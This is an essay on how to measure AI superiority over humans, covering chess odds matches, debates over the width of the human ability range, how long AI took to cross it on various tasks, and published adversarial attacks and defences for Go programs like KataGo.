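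Casual online games are less reliable evidence than any of these matches. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of the bot's public games, suggests that people stop playing or choose a harder setting once they start to win, but stay interested while they are losing. They also tend to play as fast as Leela, which makes them play worse than usual. The analysis therefore treats the bot's results as probably overstating its strength. The odds bots had played more than a million games by December 2025, but even a sample that large does not remove the bias in who keeps playing.

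### Beating people and playing perfectly

An engine that starts a rook down is almost certainly in a lost position, and no move can make the theoretical result worse. Until the human made a mistake, a player who just moved a piece back and forth would therefore be playing as perfectly as Leela. But Leela is much more likely to induce that mistake. An odds match measures this ability to induce mistakes rather than how close the engine is to perfect play.

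A post in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) explains that when two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one in practice is the one with the higher expected result, which can depend on the opponent. In the position discussed, one defence was certain to lose a rook, while another allowed a checkmate that a grandmaster might well miss. The second was the better practical choice, although a perfect opponent would have won against either.

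Leela's developers have increasingly built its bots for odds games. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, connects the first knight-odds match to Leela's "contempt" feature, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. Navara won 7–3. The developers then trained a network specifically for odds games, and the new version beat Liang nine months later. They may train such networks against Maia, a family of networks that imitate human players, according to a tentative comment on the public-game data. Ordinary Leela was already about equal to Stockfish at the time of the Navara match. Leela's results at odds improved because the training changed, so they don't show whether its ordinary play had moved closer to perfection.

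The odds bots seem to do more than set traps for humans. Kaufman argues that avoiding even exchanges is good strategy for the weaker side against anybody, since being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. He says the bots do far better than normal engines in odds games against programs that imitate people, and probably still clearly better against traditional engines, though by a smaller margin. If so, they have a more general skill at making imperfect opponents go wrong. He gives no figures for these tests in the discussion.

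One critic pointed out that the bots can't win, or even draw, unless the human blunders. This is true at such large odds, but if perfect play from the normal starting position leads to a draw, nobody has ever won a game from that position without a mistake by the opponent either. Champions' results also depend on their ability to set opponents difficult problems, so it is reasonable to include that ability when asking whether machines can beat people.

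### Which margins have a definite size

The odds results give a rough estimate of Leela's lead over a champion in slow chess. If the break-even rating at knight odds is 2600 and the Elo formula holds in odds games, a player rated 2837 would score about 80% against Leela at knight odds, and Gukesh, at 2710, would score about 65%. Leela's lead over both would then be less than a knight, and smaller still if the break-even rating is closer to the 2430 of the Benjamin match. In three-minute blitz, its lead over Nakamura was more than a rook. These estimates are for a bot that moves at blitz speed on a home computer, and an engine with more time could presumably give larger odds.

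No reliable method converts these handicaps into the 863 rating points that separate 3700 from 2837. Kaufman values a missing rook at about 4 units and a missing knight at about 3, where one unit is the pawn in front of the king's bishop. His break-even ratings for the two handicaps are 200 points apart, so one unit is worth about 200 points in that range. If the rate stayed the same down to no handicap, Leela would break even with a player rated 3200, 500 points below the top of the engine lists. There is no reason to expect a constant rate, since a grandmaster makes better use of an extra pawn than a beginner does. Still, the 500-point difference between the two estimates shows how much the size of the lead depends on the method.

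A margin is well defined when the players can meet and both have a real chance to score. "Leela without a rook scored 22 out of 31 against this field, at this time limit" is a definite fact, and so is one engine's lead over another from a stated set of openings. The claim that engines are stronger than champions at equal material is as secure as any in this area, and a long match could establish a minimum lead. An exact figure such as 863 depends on how the two rating pools are aligned, and hardly any games now test that alignment. The distance from the best engine to perfect play is even less definite, because it depends on which perfect player is chosen and no such player is available for a match.

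## Whether the human range of ability is narrow

The significance of a machine beating a champion depends partly on how far champions are above everyone else. The human range is the distance, on a stated scale, between weak and outstanding human performance. If it is narrow, a program that can beat a beginner will probably soon beat the champion too, so it hardly matters which humans are used as the standard for "superhuman". If it is wide, programs can remain better than most people but worse than the best for decades.

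### From the village idiot to Einstein

The best-known argument for a narrow range comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI. His essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences, contrasts two drawings of a scale of intelligence. One is a line from "Village Idiot" to "Einstein". The other puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a much longer line. The full argument has five steps.

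1. People deal socially only with other human minds, so the dullest and the cleverest humans mark the two ends of their mental scale.
2. The gap between the village idiot and Einstein therefore looks enormous to them.
3. But the two have nearly identical brains, with the same parts, and differ far less in design than either does from a chimpanzee.
4. On a scale that also has room for animals and possible machine minds, the gap between them is tiny.
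5. A machine that keeps improving will cross this tiny gap quickly.

The essay argues for the first four steps but makes no forecast about speed. Yudkowsky came closer to the fifth when he wrote, in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, that AI might make "an apparently sharp jump in intelligence" because people mistake the two humans for the ends of the scale. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, illustrates the idea with hypothetical dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

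The argument contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others: our judgement of mental distances is biased, the human range is narrow, and machines will cross it fast. The bias is easy to believe, since people have little practice comparing minds unlike their own. But it shows only that our impression of a wide range is poor evidence, and the range could still be wide. The width of the range also doesn't determine how fast machines will cross it, because progress within it could be difficult or could speed up.

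Yudkowsky recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the longer drawing in 2006 and said that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky meant the right side for things like a planet-sized computer. A reader commenting in Overcoming Bias' *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* suggests that Hofstadter may have wanted the line to stop at the most intelligent thing known to exist, or may have thought that Einstein was further from the village idiot than the idiot was from a chimpanzee. Only the second possibility contradicts Yudkowsky's view of the human range. The drawing has no units, so it can't show which view is right.

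### What similar brains show

Another comment on the essay points out that Einstein and a mouse also share a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Counting shared brain parts puts all mammals close together, but Yudkowsky needs a measure of design that puts the village idiot close to Einstein and far from the chimpanzee.

Even if such a measure exists, Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that we could learn little from it about how hard it is to build a genius. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, some of which go hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move. A slow car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes only an afternoon to repair because nearly all the design work is already done. Someone building a car from scratch would have to do that work first, so getting it to two miles an hour would not mean that it will soon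 go as fast as the best of them.

The most intelligent people may likewise have better copies of the same design, with fewer faults. Grace adds that a dead brain closely resembles a living one, yet machines surpassed dead brains long ago without being close to surpassing living ones. A reader replied that dead brains lack electrical activity, the most important feature of a working brain. Grace agreed and said this was her point, because brains that look alike can differ in ways that matter enormously.

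Harmful mutations could produce such faults. Each generation adds new ones and natural selection removes some of the old ones, until the additions and removals balance. The following numbers are invented, but they show how this could create a wide spread of ability:

- Each child has one new mutation that slightly impairs thinking, and selection removes 1% of the existing ones in each generation. The average then settles at 1/0.01 = 100 mutations per person.
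- If the mutations occur independently, the number per person has a standard deviation of √100 = 10.
- If each mutation costs 1.5 IQ points, IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, which is the usual value on modern tests.

The calculation does not include the difficulty of designing a better brain. The spread would be the same whether improving on the design took engineers a week or a thousand years, so it is weak evidence about how difficult the task is. Grace allows that the spread would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better mind.

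The reader who objected to the comparison with dead brains also asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of the same design. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best existing AI is by definition the best anybody has managed to build, and it would be strange for every copy of a good design to be broken. Language models have weakened this answer, because developers have often made them much more capable by training a similar design on more data with more computing power. But comparing Einstein's brain with his neighbour's doesn't help to predict whether that will continue to work.

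### How much people differ in what they can do

The argument from brains compares designs rather than performance, which is what a claim of superhuman ability is about. AI Impacts argues that human performance covers a wide range relative to the levels of performance below it, and explicitly leaves aside how much room there is above. In the Putnam, a maths competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. The fastest runners cover a mile in about a quarter of the time mediocre runners need, although their bodies have the same design.

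These examples are less clear than they look. A zero on the Putnam means the problems were too hard to measure the student's ability, not that the student has none. Productivity depends on training, luck and colleagues as well as talent, as AI Impacts partly acknowledges. Training alone can raise the middle of the range a long way, as it has for reading, which most people couldn't do a thousand years ago.

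Critics of Yudkowsky often add that the median person cannot prove a major theorem or discover general relativity, and is in this respect closer to a chimpanzee than to Einstein. This argument is partly circular, because people admire such achievements when almost nobody can manage them, so the median person would fail at them however narrow the human range was. A fairer comparison uses a task that everyone on the scale can at least attempt.

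Chess ratings provide one measure of this range. By a common rule of thumb that AI Impacts cites, a beginner is rated about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. The human record is 2882. The average player is therefore about 700 points above the beginner and 1,380 below the record. This supports the critics' view that ordinary practitioners are closer to beginners than to the best. But the upper gap is only about twice the lower one on the rating scale, which doesn't support the more extreme estimate, given by some critics, that it is ten to a thousand times as large.

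Few tasks allow a direct comparison with animals. One is the oddity problem, in which a learner has to pick the object that doesn't belong with the others. In an experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn this, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. The slowest humans were further from the fastest humans (622 trials) than from the chimpanzees (550). The human range looks wide here partly because its lower end consists of small children, who are still developing.

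Alexander considers the possibility that humans are so far above other animals that even the differences between humans are large. On an imaginary intelligence scale for all animals, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot would still be much brighter than any chimpanzee, but most of the scale would lie within the human range.

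He looked for real measurements to test this and found that the result depended on whether he subtracted or divided them. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee when measured by subtraction (5 against 2), but smaller when measured by division (a factor of three against five). Alexander's data on brain volume have the same problem. Volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The largest human brain exceeded the smallest by 450 cubic centimetres, nearly as much as the 550 that separated the smallest human brain from the largest chimpanzee brain, but the corresponding ratios are 1.4 and 2.1.

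### Wechsler's ratios

The best-known measurements that support Yudkowsky's view come from *The Range of Human Capacities* (Wechsler, 1935). David Wechsler, a psychologist who later devised some of the most widely used intelligence tests, studied how much people differ in everything from body temperature to memory. He ranked each group from lowest to highest and divided the 999th result in every thousand by the 2nd. Leaving out the first and last kept freak cases and errors from distorting the ratio.

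Stephenson (1936), in a review of *The Range of Human Capacities*, lists some of the roughly ninety ratios that Wechsler reported.

| Measurement | Ratio of 999th to 2nd person |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

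The common summary that human extremes differ two- or threefold fits most abilities in this sample, though many physical traits vary less and the hardest mental task varies more. Stephenson noticed that the ratios grow with the complexity of the ability, which suggests that more complex work, such as physics or chess, might have a wider range than anything in the table.

A ratio is meaningful only if zero on the scale means "none". The ratio between two people's body temperatures, for example, is different in Celsius and Fahrenheit. On modern IQ tests, the average of 100 is a convention. Scores of 61 and 139 have a ratio of about 2.3, but if psychologists had set the average at 1,000 and kept the same spread, the ratio would be 1.08. The Elo scale has no true zero either, so the ratio of the record chess rating to a beginner's rating, 3.6, is as arbitrary as the IQ ratio, even though it looks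 like one of Wechsler's numbers.

Stephenson gave a counterexample from an intelligence test that some 400 applicants to University College London took each year. The comparable extremes were scores of 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. Each question had a time limit, so slower candidates kept missing questions, and he argued that a longer test would increase the ratio. He agreed that people differ less than they usually believe, and thought that many readers could achieve much more than they attempted. But he considered Wechsler's result more reliable for physical traits than for mental ones.

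Wechsler also measured people's present ability, including any gains from practice. Turkheimer, in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, notes that Wechsler called this "capacity", although the word suggests a maximum that somebody could reach. The distinction matters for memory, because most people can repeat only four or five digits in reverse order, but trained memory performers can manage hundreds. A group that included some of them would have a far larger ratio.

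Small ratios in simple abilities can also produce large ones in complicated work. Suppose a scientist's output is the product of four abilities, each with a 2.5-fold range. If the abilities are unrelated and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, high and low values partly cancel, and output has a range of 2.5^√4, or about sixfold. If the same people are best at all four, the range is 2.5⁴, or about 39-fold. The tenfold differences between scientists that AI Impacts cites fall between these two figures, so they are compatible with Wechsler's ratios.

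The 999th person in a thousand, counting up from the lowest, is also far from being a world champion. If the same bell curve continued far enough, the ratio between the best person in a billion and the 2nd in a thousand would be about 4, compared with 2.5 for the original range. That ratio is still small, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve far beyond Wechsler's data.

The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) offer a modern check. Zero on their scale means no effect beyond the control group, so ratios between scores are meaningful. Randomly recruited laypeople changed agreement by 4.7 points, coached elite debaters by 9.7 (2.1 times as much), and AI systems by about 13. The 5-point gap between laypeople and debaters, with AI systems more than 3 points higher still, is what we would expect if the human range were narrow, although these group averages hide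 differences between individuals.

### How long machines took to cross the range

If the human range is narrow and AI progress is steady, machines should spend a long time below human level and then overtake champions soon after beginners. In 2020 AI Impacts collected dates for several tasks to see whether this had happened.

| Task | Beginner to top human | How the start was dated | How the end was dated |
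|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | A program with an estimated rating of 800 in 1957 | A program's rating passed the human record in 2006 |
| Go | More than 30 years | Informed guesses that programs beat beginners by 1987 | AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017 |
| StarCraft | About 21 years | Private discussions with programmers about 1998 | AlphaStar beat a strong professional in 2018 |
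| ImageNet | 3 years | A system beat the median of five untrained people in 2012 | A system beat one trained person in 2015 |

The chess figure falls to 40 years if machines finished crossing the human range with Deep Blue's match in 1997. The start date is less well supported, because AI Impacts took it from a graph whose sources it couldn't find. A second graph, also without sources, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, seven years before the first program that could play a complete game. AI Impacts chose the later start date partly to avoid overstating the width of the human range.

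AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, but Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, doesn't treat this as proof of superiority, since a short match can mislead. That October, a new version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace reasons that if the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would have won more than half. This assumes that results carry over from one opponent to another, as they do in a rating system. AI's crossing of the human range could have begun well before 1987, because early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

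*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) places the end point of that range at a high professional level. The professional whom AlphaStar beat in 2018 had finished about 13th in that year's championship series. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reported that a later version could defeat 99.8% of players, so by 2019 AI had crossed nearly all of the human range, but perhaps not all of it.

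Estimates for draughts also differ. A summary by AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years from beginner to superhuman, while its page on the human range gives about 40 years from a program that could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952 to one that beat the second-highest-rated player ever in 1994. According to the same page, programs for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* took two or three years just to cross the range of champions. AI Impacts guesses at least a decade for the whole human range, assuming that champions take up no more than a fifth of it.

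ImageNet is the only task in the table where AI crossed the human range quickly, and its human scores are the least reliable. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), Korzekwa and a few friends tried the task with no time limit and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The top of the range was Andrej Karpathy's 94.9%. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues ran a better human test, in which models did not match the best of five people until 2020. If that person's score marks the top of the range, the crossing took about eight years, although the two tests counted correct answers differently.

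How long machines spent below the human range also matters to Yudkowsky's argument. In image recognition they spent more than 14 years below it, much longer than they took to cross it, which fits his drawing. Chess contradicts the drawing, because the first complete program already played like a human beginner and the time below the range was therefore roughly zero.

Alexander's suggested explanation is that brains evolved for things like seeing and moving, and handle chess badly. He compares a person playing chess to a child whose powerful computer runs only the building game Minecraft, so the child has to make a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. A beginner's chess may then be almost as bad as chess can be, which would leave almost no space below the human range. Self-driving cars didn't fit this explanation. Driving relies on sight and movement, yet when Alexander wrote, the cars had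 been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers. He thought this might be because they were far better than people at some parts of driving and far worse at others.

AI systems seem to have moved through the human range faster in recent cases, but none of these cases covers the whole range. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 and reportedly got full marks in 2026, but all the contestants are exceptional. On ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's preferred settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the estimated average for human testers, and the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, practically reached the benchmark's human reference, which is a median of successful players, not the best human's score.

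Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. He also pointed out that AI crossed it in about five years, less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, and that AI arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. Five years is far longer than the single day in Alexander's illustration but a tenth of the time chess took. It is hard to say whether AI has finished crossing, because current models are far above most people at some tasks and below them at others, and it isn't clear that intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

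### The same chess players on two scales

Chess avoids that last problem and still gives two opposite answers. Take 800 as the rating of a beginner, 2882 as the human record and 3571 as the rating of perfect play, the figure that Regan's rule gives for a player who makes no errors. On the Elo scale, the human share of the distance from beginner to perfection is

(2882 − 800)/(3571 − 800) = 2082/2771 = 75%

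By this measure, the human range is wide, and the record holder has gone three quarters of the way to perfection.

Now measure the same players by their expected score against a perfect opponent. A second perfect player would score 50%. The record holder is 689 points behind, so the expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(689/400)) = 1.9%

A beginner would score about one point in 8.5 million games, or practically zero. The human range therefore covers 1.9 of the 50 percentage points, less than 4%. On this scale, Yudkowsky's drawing is right about chess, with the beginner and the champion close together at the left end and a long line to the right.

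Both results use the same three ratings, but they differ because 100 points count the same anywhere on the Elo scale, while the expected score hardly changes until a player gets close to the opponent's strength. A 400-point gain from 800 to 1200 multiplies a beginner's expected score against the perfect player by ten but leaves it close to zero, while the same gain from 3171 to 3571 raises the expected score from 9% to 50%.

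The rating for perfect play is the most doubtful assumption. Regan's later estimate of 3500 to 4000 changes the numbers but not the contrast.

| Assumed rating of perfect play | Human share on the Elo scale | Human share by score against perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 3500 | 77% | 5.5% |
| 3571 | 75% | 3.7% |
| 4000 | 65% | 0.3% |

The calculation also assumes that the Elo formula works across gaps of hundreds or thousands of points, where few games are available to test it, and that a perfect player has a single rating. The choice of starting point matters less, since raising the beginner's rating from 800 to 1000 lowers the Elo share only from 75% to 73%.

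Measuring the same way against a different opponent can reverse the result. Against an average player rated 1500, a beginner would be expected to score 1.7%, the record holder 99.96% and a perfect player slightly more. The human range then covers over 99.9% of the distance from beginner to perfect play, and someone who watched only such games could not tell the record holder from a perfect player.

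### Choosing a scale

The better scale depends on the purpose. The expected score against a perfect player is needed to judge whether a champion could win a game against one, which would rarely happen. Elo is better for comparing players of many different strengths because it separates them at every level.

The quality of players' moves also gives Elo some support. Regan fitted a rule in which a player's rating falls in a straight line as the average error per move rises. If the rule is extended to both ends of the human range, it predicts an average error of 0.18 for the beginner and 0.045 for the record holder, a quarter of the beginner's error. This support is weaker than it seems, because Regan had already scaled the errors so that large blunders count for less, and he fitted the line to players much stronger than a beginner.

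The most useful scale for predicting how long machines will take to cross the human range is one on which they have improved at a steady rate. Elo meets this condition surprisingly well. By AI Impacts' figures, the best chess program gained about 2,100 points from 1957 to 2006, or 43 a year, and another 656 by July 2020, or 47 a year. The early ratings are unreliable, and two averages can hide fast and slow periods. But at about 45 points a year, engines should take about 46 years to cross a human range of 2,082 points, which is close to the time they actually took.

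The expected score against a perfect player would have been a terrible guide to how fast machines would cross the human range in chess. If engine ratings share a scale with the 3571 figure for perfect play, which is a generous assumption, the best program's expected score rose from practically zero in 1957 to 2% in 2006 and 48% in 2020. The first 4% of the distance to an even score of 50% took 49 years, and almost all the rest took 14. The human range was very narrow on this scale, but machines still took half a century to cross it. The inference from a narrow range to a fast crossing therefore fails in chess, the one case with enough data to check it.

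The same test applies to intelligence in general. A forecast like the one in Alexander's illustration needs a scale that measures both the village idiot and Einstein and on which AI has improved steadily. Nobody has shown that AI improves by a constant amount each year in brain design, so brain design doesn't meet this requirement. A record of task scores could serve as the scale if the tests could measure performance below that of the weakest people and above that of the strongest. ImageNet and ARC-AGI-3 show that AI can cross the human range on some tasks in a few years or less, but a forecaster would still need a reason to expect the next task to be more like those than like chess.

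## Testing whether the lead holds against unusual opponents and positions

A rating or match score averages over many games and can hide a weakness that rarely comes up, so it helps to separate three kinds of superiority. A system is superior on average if it does better than people against the opponents and in the positions it normally meets. It is superior to every opponent if no human can beat it more often than they lose, whatever strategy they use. It is superior in every position if there is no position in which a human would reliably choose a better move.

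A program could beat every opponent without being superior in every position, as long as no opponent could steer it into the positions it plays badly. In the board game Go, a program can be far superior on average without beating every opponent or being superior in every position.

### A program trained to beat one opponent

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and try to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties.

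Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches possible continuations before it moves. Programmers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. The researchers estimated that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

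KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't just imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and then to KataGo with more search.

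The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left a few doomed stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, but the computer rules KataGo had trained under gave it no points for territory that still contained them. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary against it.

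The second adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It let KataGo form a closed ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

This adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which would take a good home computer over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find the right move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

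The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level. It plays badly from the opening and depends on a trap that a person can easily see. Once the human saves the ring, the adversary is far behind. It predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which may have weakened it, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the humans would have helped much.

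### Winning without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. It has three steps:

1. Place a small group where the program will surround it.
2. Loosely surround the program's stones while they close the ring.
3. Fill the ring's liberties before the program reacts, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

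Playing without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available on the server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anybody. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another Go program, with each program set to 100,000 visits.

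*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary by the research organisation FAR AI, notes that such rings are rare in human games but that a player can reliably create them. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests an explanation in a comment on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. In KataGo's type of network, each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours at each stage of the calculation. The network may count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. In a ring, the totals could keep circulating and include the same liberties repeatedly, making the group look much safer than it is.

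Large rings of this kind probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so KataGo's training did little to favour a better method. Wu also found that KataGo's evaluation often became correct when he edited a position to break the ring and left the rest of the fight unchanged. He was more than 70% confident that the general explanation was right.

### Three defences that did not hold

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of removing the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developers had used since December 2022, was to start a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. In the second, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo, for nine rounds. The third was to train a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board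 directly.

Each defended program then faced an adversary trained specifically against it. The last column compares the computing power used to train the two sides.

| Program under attack | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, practice with rings | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
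| KataGo, May 2024, more practice with rings | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. After the nine rounds, for example, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. But new adversaries found rings of a slightly different size or shape, and KataGo misjudged those as well, though the differences hardly matter to a person.

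The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, also worked mainly when KataGo searched little.

The vision transformer result is weaker evidence than the others, because that program only reached the level of top humans, and only with a great deal of search. The 467% in the table also overstates the computing power needed for the attack, since most of it went into the original adversary. Adapting that adversary took about 73% as much computing power as training the program. Still, the result counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on neighbouring points, because a network without that restriction had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that never builds rings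 in games against itself doesn't learn that they are dangerous.

More recent work has looked for ways to find such failures with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations that a system handles badly and doesn't need to train an opponent. In Go, no published defence seems to have stopped newly trained adversaries so far. KataGo has continued to train since May 2024, so the win rates in the table may no longer apply to its current version.

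### Three players whom no rating can describe

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary. This relationship is non-transitive, as in rock, paper, scissors.

Suppose A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and C scores 75% against A. If all three play each other equally often, each scores 50% overall and they all get the same Elo rating. The ratings then wrongly predict an even score in every pairing.

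The result is worse if A and C have never met. A scores 75% against B, and B scores 75% against C, so A is rated 191 points above B and B is rated 191 points above C. The ratings predict that A will score 90% against C, but A would actually score 25%.

The Go programs are a more extreme case. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would give it a rating about 620 points above a program that is stronger than any human, but its games on the public server would give it a novice's rating. Neither rating would predict its results against the other kind of opponent.

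Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go contains such a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In the proof, every strategy has a number, which the players signal to each other through their early moves. They then use a table to look up which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. Nobody would play like this, but the proof shows that the rules of a game don't prevent cycles.

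To see what happens among more ordinary strategies, the researchers created computer players for nine games, ranging from very weak to strong, with about 1,000 players per game for most of the games. They then sorted the players into clusters, starting with those needed for a mixture that no single player could beat on average. They removed these players and repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster means that many players of similar strength do well against different opponents.

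The clusters were largest at middling levels of skill and shrank towards both ends, giving the games the shape of a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, between people. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), which used over a billion human games, found that players have more difficulty raising their ratings at levels where cycles are common.

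If cycles are rare at the top, ratings should work well for comparing champions with strong engines. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo is an exception, because a novice-level program beats it. Czarnecki and colleagues could hardly have found this exception, because their Go players were general search programs, none of them trained to exploit a particular opponent. They also used a 3 by 3 board, whereas the ring attack works only on boards of at least 12 by 12. Their results therefore support ratings for players who try to play well against everybody, but not for an opponent built to beat one program.

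### Fortresses in chess

No known equivalent of the ring attack lets people regularly beat today's leading chess engines from the normal starting position. But the engines do misjudge some positions. The best-known type is the fortress, in which the side with fewer pieces arranges them so that the other side can't break through, however many extra pieces it has, and the game is a draw.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its position as better by the equivalent of seven pawns. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns, which normally means a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. This shows that Stockfish wasn't superior in every position. Since Leela, which evaluated this one better, is also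 an engine, the game doesn't show that a person would have done better.

A position named after the mathematician Roger Penrose allows a more direct comparison with people. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. But Black's queen and rooks are trapped behind pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. A person who notices this doesn't need to calculate far ahead.

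*Diversifying AI* (2023) tested engines on variations of the position and reports that Stockfish failed to recognise one of them as a draw. That variation gives Black nine pawns, one more than a player can ever have, so it could not occur in a real game. The failure counts against Stockfish only if "every position" includes positions that can be set up on a board but not reached in play.

A wrong estimate also doesn't always lead to a wrong move. An engine playing White in the Penrose position might evaluate its position as losing and still shuffle its king correctly. The error affects the result when it leads the engine to choose a worse move, for example to exchange pieces and allow a fortress when another move would have won.

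Some misjudgements disappear with more search. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Stockfish 14 at first rated Black ahead by 2.84 pawns in Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position in which White can force checkmate in 30 half-moves (single turns by one player). In a corrected version of the puzzle, the engine found the right move only at a nominal depth of 37, because it saves time by searching less promising moves less thoroughly. These tests date from 2021 to 2024, and newer engines may solve the same positions. They might still misevaluate other fortresses, just as KataGo could beat old attacks but remained vulnerable to new ones.

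### Changed rules

A grandmaster told a minute before the game that castling is forbidden can start playing at once, but how an engine responds depends on the rule change.

- **The program already allows for it.** Stockfish can play without castling if the description of the starting position says that neither side may castle. It also supports Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row.
- **The change affects which moves are legal.** If knights could suddenly move three squares instead of two, an unmodified engine would reject legal moves and couldn't play the game. A programmer would have to change its code.
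- **The change affects the aim.** In giveaway chess, players try to lose all their pieces. An engine with the new rules but its old way of evaluating positions would try to keep its pieces, except where its search reached the end of the game.

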